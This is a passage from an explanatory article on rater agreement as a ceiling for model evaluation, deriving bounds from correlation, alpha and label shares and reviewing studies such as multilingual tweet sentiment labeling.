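|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Perfect model | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | One rater with the rest | – | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | Perfect model | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
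| 0.4 | One rater with the rest | – | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | Perfect model | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | One rater with the rest | – | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | Perfect model | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | One rater with the rest | – | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The ceiling approaches 1 as the number of raters grows, however low r, the correlation between two raters, is. The human baseline, which is one rater's correlation with the average of the others, approaches only √r, because averaging removes error from the gold standard but not from the rater being tested. With ten raters and an r of only 0.2, the ceiling is still 0.85, more than twice the human baseline.

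The first few extra raters raise the ceiling the most. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates a single-rating reliability of only 0.14 for people's ratings of how safe a place looks in an image. The highest correlation a model could reach with the averaged ratings rises from 0.37 with one rating per image to 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The study's own model reached 0.26, about 35% of the ceiling for the ratings actually collected, so low agreement between raters does not fully explain its weak result.

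Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, report both √R_k and the human baseline and call them ceilings. Their 304 participants rated how likely someone would be to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person with phrases such as "a chiseled jawline". Wan and colleagues say that a model may occasionally exceed either figure because of sampling noise. That is a good explanation for a score above √R_k, but a model can beat the human baseline in any amount of data if its scores contain less error than one person's. The baseline is therefore not a ceiling, and several of the 16 language models they tested scored above it.

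A model that beats one rater may still be no better than the average of a few. The average of m raters correlates with the average of k others at √(R_m × R_k), so we can solve for the m that would match the model's score. By this method, *SCRIBE* finds that its combined language models did as well as the average of 2.6 people on words without a sentence, 5.1 people on words in the weakening sentences, and 4.1 people on words in the strengthening sentences. The three correlations were between 75% and 81% of the ceiling.

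### Alpha and squared error as scores

Some researchers score a model by its alpha with a rater instead of its correlation. Suppose a perfect model and one rater score the same texts. The model's score differs from the rater's only by the rater's error, so Dₒ is 1 − r. Half of the pooled scores have a variance of r and the other half a variance of 1. The average squared difference between two random scores is twice the average variance, so Dₑ is 1 + r. This gives

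alpha of a perfect model with one rater = 1 − (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r) = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

If r is 0.4, the perfect model's alpha with each rater is 0.57, while the raters' alpha with each other is 0.40. Richie and colleagues describe a strict bound in which no model can agree with two raters more than they agree with each other. Under these assumptions, that bound is false for every r between 0 and 1.

A less accurate model can get a higher alpha than a perfect one. Any rater's scores are more spread out than the true valences because they also contain error, and alpha is lower when two sets of scores have different spreads. If the model multiplies each true valence's distance from the average by 1 ÷ √r, the two spreads match and alpha equals the correlation, √r. With an r of 0.4 the multiplier is 1.58, so on a scale centered on 5 a sentence with a true valence of 7 gets 8.2. The stretched scores are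 farther from both the true valences and the rater's scores, so Dₒ rises from 0.60 to 0.74. Alpha still rises from 0.57 to 0.63 because Dₑ rises proportionally more, from 1.40 to 2.00.

Squared error does not have this problem. A perfect model's expected squared error against the average of k raters is the error variance of that average:

floor on squared error = error variance of one rating ÷ k = Dₒ ÷ 2k

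The five invented sentences had a Dₒ of 6.00 and three raters, so a perfect model's expected mean squared error against the gold scores is 1.0. The example model's error is 3.0, about three times as high.

Comparing a model's mean squared error with the floor set by rater error also reveals errors that a correlation would miss. When language models in *SCRIBE* scored words without a sentence, their mean squared error was 2.59, against a floor of 0.36. Their scores were about one point lower than people's, which accounts for 42% of their error but doesn't affect their correlation.

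### Dividing a model's correlation by the ceiling

A correlation of 0.70 is close to perfect if the ceiling is 0.76 and much less impressive if it is 0.93. Spearman's correction for attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by measurement error, puts such results on a common footing:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

A model that always gives the same score to the same text has a reliability of 1, so the correction divides its correlation by the ceiling, √R_k. If a model correlates at 0.70 with the average of five raters whose r is 0.4, the ceiling is 0.88 and the corrected correlation is 0.70 ÷ 0.88, or 0.80. This estimates the model's correlation with the average of an unlimited number of raters.

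Models whose outputs vary from run to run have a reliability below 1. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity* (2026) trained ten versions of each image model, used the average correlation between their predictions as the model's reliability, and included it in the calculation of the ceiling. With a reliability of 0.77 for the human average and 0.90 for the model, the ceiling drops from √0.77 ≈ 0.88 to √(0.77 × 0.90) ≈ 0.83. The lower ceiling is reasonable for estimating what the model's architecture could learn in principle. The ceiling of 0.88 is the better choice for judging how well the model will perform in use, because variation between runs is part of the model's error.

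Ceilings also help explain why a model does worse on some texts than others. In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) compared people's ratings of speech recordings with those of a model that predicts sound quality.

| Recordings | Model's correlation | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Clean | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| With bursts of distortion | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

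The ratings were less reliable for the clean and the distorted recordings, which explains part of the drop. The corrected correlation also falls, so the model itself is worse on those recordings. The same comparison would help with a sentiment model that does well on reviews but badly on a mostly neutral novel, because alpha is lower when the texts are similar in sentiment.

The correction is least trustworthy when reliability is low, because it then divides by a small and uncertain number. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated psychological experiments with a true correlation of 0.80 and got corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72. Even with good data, the corrected correlation can exceed 1. In *SCRIBE*, two rounds of ratings of the same words correlated at 0.81, and the corrected figure was 1.02. An excess this small is probably estimation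 error.

Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* repeats some cautions that the psychologist Paul Muchinsky published in 1996. Correcting a correlation for measurement error does not improve the measurements, and a corrected correlation is not directly comparable with an uncorrected one, so a team that reports a corrected 0.80 has not matched another team's uncorrected 0.80.

### Errors that raters share

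All of these formulas assume that raters' errors are independent. Suppose a researcher wants to know how readers of a whole novel perceive each sentence, but the raters see the sentences in isolation and all miss the same ironies. If 30% of the variance in one rater's scores comes from the valence the researcher wants to measure, 10% from the shared misreadings and 60% from independent error, the raters correlate at 0.4, and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.88 for the average of five raters. But a model that output exactly the valence the researcher wants would reach only 0.76. A model that also learned the misreadings from these raters' labels could reach 0.88, even though it would be worse for the researcher's purpose.

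Shared errors can raise or lower a correlation. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that Spearman's correction is valid for uncorrelated errors that add to the true score, but that other kinds of error need different formulas.

Cumlin tested the ceiling on four real datasets by splitting each dataset's raters into random halves. If the method works, the square of the ceiling calculated from one half should equal the correlation between the two halves' averages. Both values were 0.80 for a set of speech clips, 0.73 for films, and 0.50 for the emotional intensity of songs. They matched less closely for a second set of speech clips, at 0.26 and 0.30 respectively. These results support the arithmetic, but both halves came from the same pool of raters, so the test could not have detected an error that the whole pool shared.

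### Texts that divide their readers

The rating model assumes every text has one true valence, even a sentence like "Well, that went brilliantly" that people read in two opposite ways. The ceiling formula still works, because Cumlin's proof defines the perfect model as one that predicts the expected average rating. However, the formula limits only how well a model can predict averages. A sentiment model given data on who the rater is and how that person tends to read irony could predict part of what the formula treats as error, so its correlation with that one rater could exceed √r.

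Such a sentence also has far more rater error than "The train leaves at nine", whereas the one-way formula assumes equal error variance for every text. This is fairly easy to fix. Cumlin estimates the error separately for each text, by dividing the variance of its ratings by the number of ratings, and then averages these estimates:

ceiling = √(1 − average error variance of the texts' means ÷ variance of the texts' means)

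For the five invented sentences, the highest possible correlation is √(1 − 1.0 ÷ 5.3), or 0.90. Five sentences are only enough to show the method, and Cumlin suggests using at least 50 texts with three or more ratings each.

The formula also allows for different numbers of ratings per text, which can matter a lot. The films in Cumlin's test had between 5 and 583 ratings each. A version of the intraclass correlation that assumes equal numbers gave a reliability of 0.90 for the average. Cumlin's estimate was 0.72, close to the correlation of 0.73 between the two halves of the raters.

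A simpler remedy is to use the harmonic mean of the number of raters as k in the Spearman–Brown formula, as ten Hove and colleagues do in their reliability formulas. If half the texts have two ratings and half have ten, the ordinary average is six but the harmonic mean is 3.3. With an r of 0.4, the ceiling is 0.83 using the harmonic mean, compared with 0.89 using the ordinary average.

### Raters who are not interchangeable

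Interval alpha treats any two raters as interchangeable. Ten Hove and colleagues defend the general idea of treating raters as a sample from a larger pool, even when the researcher recruited whoever was available, because a repeat of the study would probably use other people.

But alpha also counts a rater's consistent tendency to score high or low as error, which can make the estimated ceiling too low. For the two raters whose scores always differed by two points, the alpha of 0.40 implies a ceiling of 0.76 for their average, although a perfect model could reach 1.00. When the same raters score every text and the researcher scores models by correlation, the consistency version of the intraclass correlation is a better estimate of r. For raters who divide the texts among them, ten Hove and colleagues give a formula that counts part of the difference between raters' tendencies as error. That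 part is larger when the sets of raters for different texts overlap less.

### Spearman correlation and tied texts

The formulas are exact for Pearson correlation and approximate for Spearman correlation. Researchers also apply the correction to Spearman correlations. *The reliability paradox*, for example, does so with scores from psychological tasks. The approximation usually makes little difference if both the valences and the errors follow a bell curve. In that case, two raters with a Pearson correlation of 0.40 have a Spearman correlation of about 0.385. Using 0.385 in the formulas for five raters gives a ceiling of 0.870, compared with an exact Spearman ceiling of 0.867.

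When most of the text is neutral, averaging more raters may not raise the ceiling on Spearman correlation. Suppose 90 of 100 sentences have a true valence of exactly 5 and the other 10 have a true valence of 8, and raters score them on a continuous slider with errors of about 0.1 points. A perfect model's Pearson correlation with one rater is 0.99, but its Spearman correlation is only 0.52, because the errors put the 90 neutral sentences in a random order and ranks don't reflect how small the differences are. Two raters have a Spearman correlation of 0.27 with each other. From this, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that averaging five raters would raise the ceiling to 0.81, but it would stay at 0.52 because the neutral sentences would still be in random order.

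Researchers can avoid the approximation by working with ranks. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) uses the fact that ranking items by their average rank across raters gives the highest possible average Spearman correlation with those raters. Comparing this ranking with each rater gives an upper estimate of the ceiling, because each rater helped to produce it. Recomputing the ranking without the rater being compared gives a lower estimate. Both estimates are for a model scored against individual raters, so they will usually be lower than the ceiling for a model scored against the raters' average.

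## The highest accuracy a perfect model can reach with categorical labels

The reliability formulas for valence assume scores that can be averaged, so they don't apply to labels such as negative, neutral and positive. The equivalent calculation for labels starts from the share of raters who would choose each label for a given text. A perfect model can always match one rater at least as often as two raters match each other. The size of the difference depends on how the disagreement is spread over the texts, which can't be worked out from the agreement rate alone.

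### The share of raters who would choose each label

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, defines a text's label shares as the probabilities that a rater drawn at random from a given population, working under given instructions, would choose each label. Suppose that 70% of raters would call "The lamp in her window was out again" negative, 20% neutral and 10% positive. Two randomly drawn raters agree if both choose negative, both choose neutral or both choose positive:

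probability that two raters agree = 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

A model has to commit to one label. Its best choice is negative, which matches a random rater 70% of the time:

highest accuracy against one rater = largest share = 0.70

A perfect model's expected accuracy on a text is the share of raters who choose the most common label. This is never lower than the rate at which two raters agree, which is the sum of the squared shares. Suppose 70% of raters call a text negative, 20% neutral and 10% positive. A model that predicts negative matches a random rater 70% of the time, while two random raters agree 54% of the time. The agreement rate is an average of the three shares, each weighted by itself, so it can't exceed the largest share. The two are equal only if raters are unanimous or split evenly between the labels they use. One unevenly split text is therefore enough to disprove the claim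 that no model can match raters more often than they match each other, which Richie and colleagues also refuted by simulation.

For a whole dataset, the measurement ceiling against one rater is the share of raters who chose each text's most common label, averaged over all texts. This ceiling is comparable to raw agreement, not alpha, because accuracy is not corrected for chance. Machine learning researchers usually work with 1 minus this ceiling, which they call the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any model can have.

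### Scoring against a majority vote

The ceiling rises if the gold standard is a majority vote instead of one rater's label. Suppose raters split 70/30 between two possible labels for a text. Two raters agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and the best model, which predicts the more popular label, matches one rater with probability 0.70. With three raters, the more popular label wins if all three choose it (0.343) or exactly two do (0.441), so the best model matches the majority with probability 0.784. That probability is 0.837 with five raters and 0.90 with nine.

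The human baseline rises much less, because the rater being tested still picks the unpopular label 30% of the time. One rater matches the majority of three others with probability 0.61 and the majority of five others with probability 0.63, and adding more raters cannot raise this above 0.70.

The accuracy ceiling against one rater is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling against a majority vote. Inoshita treats these two ways of scoring separately, along with a third that uses the full distribution of labels.

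### Why the agreement rate does not determine the ceiling

With two labels, a text's agreement rate determines its largest share. If the popular label has share p, the agreement rate a is p² + (1 − p)², and a little algebra turns this into 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)². Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) ÷ 2

Putting a dataset's average agreement, A, into this formula gives the right ceiling only if all the texts are equally ambiguous. When A is 0.75, the formula gives 0.854. But suppose raters are unanimous on half of the texts and split 50/50 on the other half. Average agreement is still (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75, but the best model gets all of the clear texts and half of the split ones right, so the ceiling is 0.75.

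The table compares three datasets that all have an agreement rate of about 0.75.

| Texts | Ceiling against one rater | Against a majority of three | Against a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All split 85/15 | 0.854 | 0.942 | 0.975 |
| Half split 70/30, half split 96/4 | 0.830 | 0.890 | 0.918 |
| Half unanimous, half split 50/50 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

In the last dataset, extra raters don't help, because the majority label of a 50/50 text is as random with five raters as with one, and no model can predict it better than chance. Extra raters help only a little when texts are close to 50/50. If the split is 51/49, a majority vote of 101 raters would raise the ceiling only to about 0.58.

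The formula overestimates the ceiling of a mixed dataset because it is concave. On a graph with a text's agreement on the horizontal axis and its ceiling on the vertical axis, the formula draws a curve that runs from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1) and bows above the straight line between those points. It climbs steeply at first, so a text with an agreement rate of only 0.58 already has a ceiling of 0.70. Every text lies somewhere on the curve. The dataset's agreement and ceiling are both averages over its texts, and averaging points on a curve that bows upward gives a point on or below the curve. It can't fall below the straight line, where the ceiling equals the agreement. With two labels, then,

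A ≤ ceiling against one rater ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) ÷ 2

The upper limit comes from work on a different problem. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart studied the nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar item in its training data. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, use Cover and Hart's inequality, which covers any number of labels, C:

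lowest possible error ≥ D ÷ (1 + √(1 − C × D ÷ (C − 1)))

Here D is the error rate of the nearest-neighbor classifier with unlimited training data. The most similar text is then practically the same text, so copying its label is like asking a second rater. For two labels, *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives this error rate as the average of 2 × share × (1 − share), which is how often two raters disagree, so we can replace D with 1 − A. At an agreement rate of 0.75, a perfect model's accuracy is at most 0.854 with two labels, 0.860 with three and 0.863 with five, so the number of labels makes little difference at this level of agreement.

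Renggli and colleagues used this inequality to build a tool that developers can use to check whether their target accuracy is realistic before they pay to train a model. The tool estimates D by running a nearest-neighbor classifier, so it doesn't need several ratings per text.

### Estimating the ceiling from a few raters

If researchers knew what share of raters would choose each label for every text, they could calculate the lowest possible error directly instead of bounding it with an inequality. For two labels, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate this error by averaging each text's smaller share. In practice, researchers have to estimate the shares from a limited number of raters.

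Estimating the ceiling from the share of raters who chose each label gives too high a value, on average, when there are few raters. If raters in general split 70/30 on a text, three of them will all agree 37% of the time, which makes the text look perfectly clear. The smaller share averages 0.21 over all possible outcomes instead of 0.30, so the estimated ceiling averages 0.79 when the true ceiling is 0.70. For a 50/50 text, the estimate averages 0.75 with three raters and 0.56 with fifty, when the true ceiling is 0.50. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that the estimated minimum error is never too high on average. They also show that the bias shrinks quickly as raters are added if the texts have a clear favorite label, and slowly if they are close to evenly split.

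The agreement rate doesn't have this bias, and two raters per text are enough to estimate it. But it gives only a range for the ceiling, and the range can be too wide to be useful.

Inoshita shows that the estimated accuracy limit on GoEmotions, a collection of 57,828 online comments with about 3.4 raters each, depends heavily on the estimator. After grouping the emotion labels into seven categories, Inoshita estimated the lowest possible error against one rater in several ways. The raw label shares gave 0.258, and an estimator designed for small samples gave 0.391. A publicly available classifier had an error of 0.388, so it could still improve by 13 percentage points by the first estimate but has already reached the limit by the second. With four sentiment-level categories, the two estimates were 0.227 and 0.328, and the classifier's error was 0.350.

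Inoshita also tested the estimators on simulated data with a known lowest error of 0.261. With three raters per text, the raw shares underestimated this error by 0.072, and the small-sample estimator overestimated it by 0.064. A third method, which learns typical patterns of disagreement from the whole dataset, was off by only 0.001 on average. The test slightly favored this method because the simulated data came from the same family of distributions that the method assumes. For the real comments, Inoshita claims only that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is unavoidable.

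Ishida and colleagues suggest that a model with an error below the estimated minimum may have overfitted the test set. Another possible explanation is that the raters whose labels were used for the estimate had less information than the original labelers. Ushio and colleagues describe a model whose error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was below the minimum estimated from a later round of human labels. The later raters had seen shrunken versions of the photographs, which are harder to recognize, while the original labels came from a process that began with the full-size ones. The same could happen with sentences from a novel if the gold standard came from people who had read the chapter and the label shares came from people who saw one sentence at a time.

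### Accuracy against a correct label

So far, a "perfect" model has meant one that always predicts the raters' most common label. Some texts also have a correct label, which the raters may miss. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates two sources of disagreement: raters may differ about what the label should be, or they may apply their own view inconsistently. A positive label for "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" is almost certainly a mistake. The text about the lamp in the window may have no correct label, in which case a model's accuracy against a correct label is undefined.

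Suppose the context makes it clear that "Well, that went brilliantly" is sarcastic, so the correct label is negative, but only 70% of raters notice the sarcasm. A model that always labels such sentences correctly will score 0.70 against one rater's labels and 0.837 against the majority label of five raters, although its true accuracy is 1. Adding more raters brings the score closer to 1.

Now suppose that only 30% of raters notice the sarcasm. The correct model scores 0.30 against one rater, 0.216 against a majority of three and 0.163 against a majority of five. A model that misses the sarcasm every time scores 0.837 against the majority of five. In this case, adding raters makes the gold standard worse. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions under which majority voting recovers the true labels as well as any method could, including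 a limit on how noisy the raters are.

Careless mistakes are easier to handle than shared ones. Renggli and colleagues give a formula for how the ceiling changes when random labels replace some of the original ones. With three labels and a ceiling of 0.90 against one rater, the ceiling falls to 0.843 if raters choose at random 10% of the time. The best output for each text stays the same.

Researchers can sometimes compare a model with its raters even when nobody knows the correct labels. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive one bound for each side:

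average true accuracy of the raters ≤ √(average agreement between raters)

true accuracy of the model ≥ accuracy of the model against the gold standard

If the model's lower bound is above the raters' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average rater.

The upper bound on rater accuracy assumes that one rater being right about a text doesn't make another less likely to be right. The probability that two raters are both right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Raters agree whenever both are right, so their agreement rate is also at least this product. If raters agree 75% of the time, their average accuracy is at most √0.75, or 0.866. Xu and colleagues' strict version also counts each rater's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises the bound to 0.913 for three raters.

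The bound on the model assumes that when the gold label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the correct label than any particular wrong one. Such a model loses more points to errors in the gold labels than it gains from them.

Xu and colleagues first checked both assumptions on tasks with known answers. Ten people looked at 100 images of scattered shapes and named the most common color or shape. Both assumptions held. They then turned to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, each rated by three people, and took the models' scores from earlier publications.

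| | Two labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' average true accuracy, strict upper bound | 0.960 | 0.790 |
| Same, without self-agreement | 0.939 | 0.660 |
| Best model's accuracy against the gold standard | 0.971 | 0.591 |

With two labels, the best model, StructBERT, was above both bounds, but the margin is small for a test set of 1,821 sentences. Xu and colleagues calculated a confidence score, a minimum probability that the model really beats the average rater, and got 0.47 by one method and 0.62 by another. With five labels, no model reached either bound. That doesn't show that the models are worse than the raters, because the model's true accuracy is at least 0.591 and the raters' is at most 0.660.

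For sentiment, the doubtful assumption is the one about the model, because a model trained on people's labels can learn the misreadings they share. When the gold label is wrong, the model will then tend to be wrong in the same way, so its score against the gold standard will overstate its true accuracy. This problem doesn't arise when people label the most common color among shapes in an image, since nobody is systematically misled about that. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of trusted labels to check the assumptions. For tweets, the people who wrote them could supply these labels.

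### Dropping the texts that raters dispute

Many researchers avoid the problem by deleting texts that raters disagree on. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes "disagreement removal" as a widespread practice. Deleting these texts raises the highest accuracy a perfect model can reach, but only on the texts that remain.

*RuSentiTweet* (Smetanin, 2022) is a typical case. Three raters labeled each of 15,000 Russian tweets as negative, neutral, positive, a speech act (such as a greeting or thanks) or "skip" if the sentiment was unclear. A tweet got a label if at least two raters chose it. The three raters all chose different labels for 1,608 tweets (10.7%), which Smetanin removed as extremely noisy and unclear, leaving 13,392.

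Dropping texts that have no majority label raises the highest accuracy a perfect model can reach. Suppose three raters independently label a text, each choosing among three labels with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The most likely label wins a majority with probability 0.784, another label wins with probability 0.132, and all three raters differ with probability 0.084. If the researcher keeps the texts on which all three differ and picks one of the three labels at random, a perfect model can reach an accuracy of at most 0.812. If the researcher drops those texts, the maximum rises to 0.784 ÷ 0.916, or 0.856.

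Removing texts when all three raters choose different labels is also a poor way to detect ambiguity. If readers split 50/50 between negative and neutral, at least two of the three raters must agree, so the text always stays in the dataset with a gold label that is effectively random. Even a text that splits readers evenly among three labels is kept 78% of the time. The rule removes some texts for which readers clearly favor one label, because the three raters happened to choose different ones.

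Removing tweets on which no two raters agreed can also make the raters look more reliable. Smetanin reports an alpha of 0.50 with the nominal difference function and 0.56 with one that treats neutral and positive as closer together than negative and positive, but doesn't say whether the removed tweets were included. If the raters used each label about as often as it appears in the final dataset, a nominal alpha of 0.50 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 0.64. By Cover and Hart's inequality, the highest accuracy a perfect model could reach against one rater's labels would then be between 0.64 and 0.79. If the nominal alpha covers only the tweets that were kept, including the 1,608 removed tweets would lower it to about 0.41.

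The best model Smetanin trained, RuBERT, reached an average F1 of 0.66 over the five labels on a held-out fifth of the remaining tweets. A system that monitors public opinion on Twitter will also have to classify tweets like those Smetanin removed, and it will do worse on them by any measure based on the raters' labels. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.70 on the 13,392 remaining tweets. The three raters chose three different labels for each of the other 1,608, so the model can match at most one rater, and its expected accuracy against a randomly chosen rater is at most one third. Its accuracy over all 15,000 tweets would be at most 0.66.

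## Tests of whether models can score above human agreement

A perfect model can match a rater more closely than two raters match each other, both for valence scores and for labels. Real models make mistakes, so experiments are needed to find out whether any of them can do this. For about 25 years, few researchers in language processing ran such experiments, because many assumed that human agreement was the limit.

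### From a limit on measurement to a limit on models

The earliest of the six statements that Boguslav and Cohen collected comes from research on word meanings. In *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) wanted to know what counts as a good score for their programs, which decide which meaning of a word a passage uses, such as whether "sentence" refers to a judge's punishment or a grammatical unit. Their lower bound was the score of a program that always picks a word's most common meaning, about 75% for words with more than one meaning. For the upper bound, they assumed that how well researchers can measure performance depends mostly on how reliably people can supply the right answers.

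This upper bound changed with the task. Julia Jorgensen had asked nine people to sort sentences into piles by the meaning of a noun. Gale and colleagues calculated that these people agreed only 68% of the time, which was lower than the score of the program that ignores context. They therefore gave five people the easier task of deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two lines, and reported 96.8% agreement. They said they wanted a high figure because a test can only separate better programs from worse ones if there is a gap between the two bounds.

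The 68% is the rate at which people agreed with each other, whereas the 96.8% is the average rate at which each of the five people matched the majority, with their own vote included. Judging by their individual scores, any two of the five agreed about 94% of the time. These last two rates are close because the five were almost unanimous. If each rater had a 70% chance of choosing one label and a 30% chance of choosing the other on every text, two raters would agree 58% of the time, but each of five raters would match the majority 75% of the time.

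Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, quote Gale and colleagues on the point that agreement limits how well researchers can measure performance. They ask whether anyone could expect a program to match human labels 95% of the time when people match each other only 75% of the time, and add that human agreement is therefore generally viewed as the upper bound on a program's performance. They are right that a model could not reach 95%, because at 75% agreement Cover and Hart's inequality limits it to about 87% against one rater's labels, however many label categories there are. But their argument does not rule out 80% or 85%. Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim go further and treat average agreement as an upper bound on the accuracy of any classifier.

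Boguslav and Cohen looked for a proof that human agreement sets an upper limit on model scores. A language-processing researcher and a professional literature search service each ran a search, and neither found one. Boguslav and Cohen also report that no paper asserting the limit cites a source for it. That is slightly too strong, since Resnik and Lin cite Gale and colleagues, who assumed the limit but did not derive it.

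The 2017 paper had little effect at first. By March 2022 it had only seven citations, according to Richie and colleagues, who list 15 later papers that make the same claim, one of them by Richie. In lecture slides for a University of Edinburgh course, Ivan Titov tells students they can think of the agreement rate as an upper bound on a system's accuracy. The belief can also create extra work. In 2015 Felix Hill and colleagues collected a new set of word-similarity ratings, SimLex-999, partly because models had reached the level of rater agreement on the older sets, which seemed to leave no room for improvement.

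### Tweets in 13 languages

The largest test of whether sentiment models can score above human agreement is *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, the 2016 study that proposed rater agreement as an approximate upper bound on model performance. In about 38 person-months, 83 people labeled more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the tweets were labeled twice, either by the same rater, to measure self-agreement, or by two different raters. Mozetič and colleagues then trained classifiers on nine tenths of each dataset and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every tenth.

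The study uses interval alpha to score both raters and classifiers, with the labels counted as −1, 0 and 1, so the two sets of figures are comparable. The classifiers were support vector machines, which draw a boundary between labels based on how often words and word pairs occur. Language models have long since replaced them, so the scores don't show what a current model can do, but they can still be used to test whether rater agreement limits a classifier's performance.

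| Tweets | Two raters | Classifier | Same rater twice | Square root of the two-rater alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.613 | 0.516 | 0.739 | 0.78 |
| Polish | 0.571 | 0.536 | 0.757 | 0.76 |
| Slovenian | 0.485 | 0.459 | 0.683 | 0.70 |
| Bulgarian | 0.367 | 0.378 | 0.719 | 0.61 |
| German | 0.344 | 0.425 | 0.666 | 0.59 |
| DJIA30 (English tweets about Dow Jones stocks) | 0.438 | 0.475 | 0.815 | 0.66 |

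The classifier figures for Polish, Slovenian and Bulgarian are the peaks that Mozetič and colleagues saw as they added training tweets in batches of 10,000. The others are for the full datasets.

Mozetič and colleagues find support for their hypothesis in Polish and Slovenian. The Polish classifier improved until it had 150,000 tweets and the Slovenian one until it had 70,000, and both peaked just below the raters' alpha. The English classifier was still improving when the labeled tweets ran out, so the researchers attribute the gap between its score and the raters' alpha to too little training data.

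After the plateau, more tweets did not help these classifiers, but other changes might have. The study compared six classifiers, found no significant difference between the best of them, and concluded that the training data matters more than the type of model. But five of the six were variants of the support vector machine, and all six used the same word counts, so none of them could use information that the counts leave out. The result also depends on the measure. The Polish classifier already scored above the raters on F1 (0.677 against 0.666) and accuracy (0.626 against 0.614).

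In three rows of the table the classifier's alpha is higher than the raters'. The difference is within the margin of error for Bulgarian and DJIA30, but not for German, where the 95% interval is 0.32 to 0.37 for the raters and 0.41 to 0.44 for the classifier. Mozetič and colleagues respond that an alpha below about 0.4 is a poor guide to the difficulty of the task and that researchers shouldn't use it to estimate a classifier's limit. They may be right that such labels are bad, but they chose the cut-off after seeing the results, and using it to set aside counterexamples makes their hypothesis hard to refute.

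One other apparent counterexample does fail. On a joint set of Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian tweets, the classifier scored 0.465, while the raters' agreement was 0.329. But the agreement figure comes only from the Serbian tweets. One much more consistent person labeled all the Croatian and Bosnian tweets, which make up about two thirds of the set.

### Why the raters' alpha was the wrong limit for the tweets

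In the table's six datasets, only 3% to 12% of the tweets had labels from two different people, so the gold label is nearly always one person's label, including that person's errors. Under the valence formulas, the highest alpha any model can reach against one rater is the square root of the alpha between raters, shown in the last column.

Even a perfect classifier may not score that high, because it can assign only three labels. If all the disagreement is on tweets that split readers evenly between neighboring labels, its limit falls to roughly the raters' alpha. The true limit is probably in between. So the Polish classifier that seemed to have reached its limit at 0.536 may have been as much as 0.22 below its true limit.

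Self-agreement was higher than the classifier's alpha in all 16 datasets on which the study reports a classifier, which also suggests that the classifiers had room to improve. For five of the languages, one person labeled everything, so agreement between raters could not be measured. In those five, self-agreement ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 and the classifiers' alpha from 0.39 to 0.52.

Self-agreement was most useful for finding bad raters. One person labeled more than 95% of the roughly 275,000 Spanish tweets and labeled 40,116 of them twice, with a self-agreement alpha of only 0.244. The classifier trained on the Spanish labels reached an alpha of 0.110, barely better than chance. Mozetič and colleagues conclude that most of the work on the Spanish tweets was wasted.

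### Twenty systems that beat rater agreement

Boguslav and Cohen searched published papers for systems that scored higher than the agreement between human raters. They started with about 100 papers and found six with at least one such system, 20 systems in all. None of the six is about sentiment. The tasks include finding medical terms in clinical notes, detecting lies in recordings of real trials, and spotting misplaced word stress in German spoken by French speakers. The systems' median F1 was 0.836 and the median agreement was 0.75.

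Most of these tests compare a model's F1 with the raters' kappa. Boguslav and Cohen justify this by noting that the two are equal when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when raters mark phrases in a long text and leave countless others unmarked. Chance agreement on sentiment labels is much higher. The two invented raters in the section on alpha agreed on 46 neutral and 46 positive sentences and split on 8, which gives a kappa of 0.84. A model that copied the first rater's labels would get an F1 of 0.92 against the second rater. It would seem to beat human agreement by 0.08, the median margin of the 20 systems, although it agrees with the second rater exactly as well as the first rater does.

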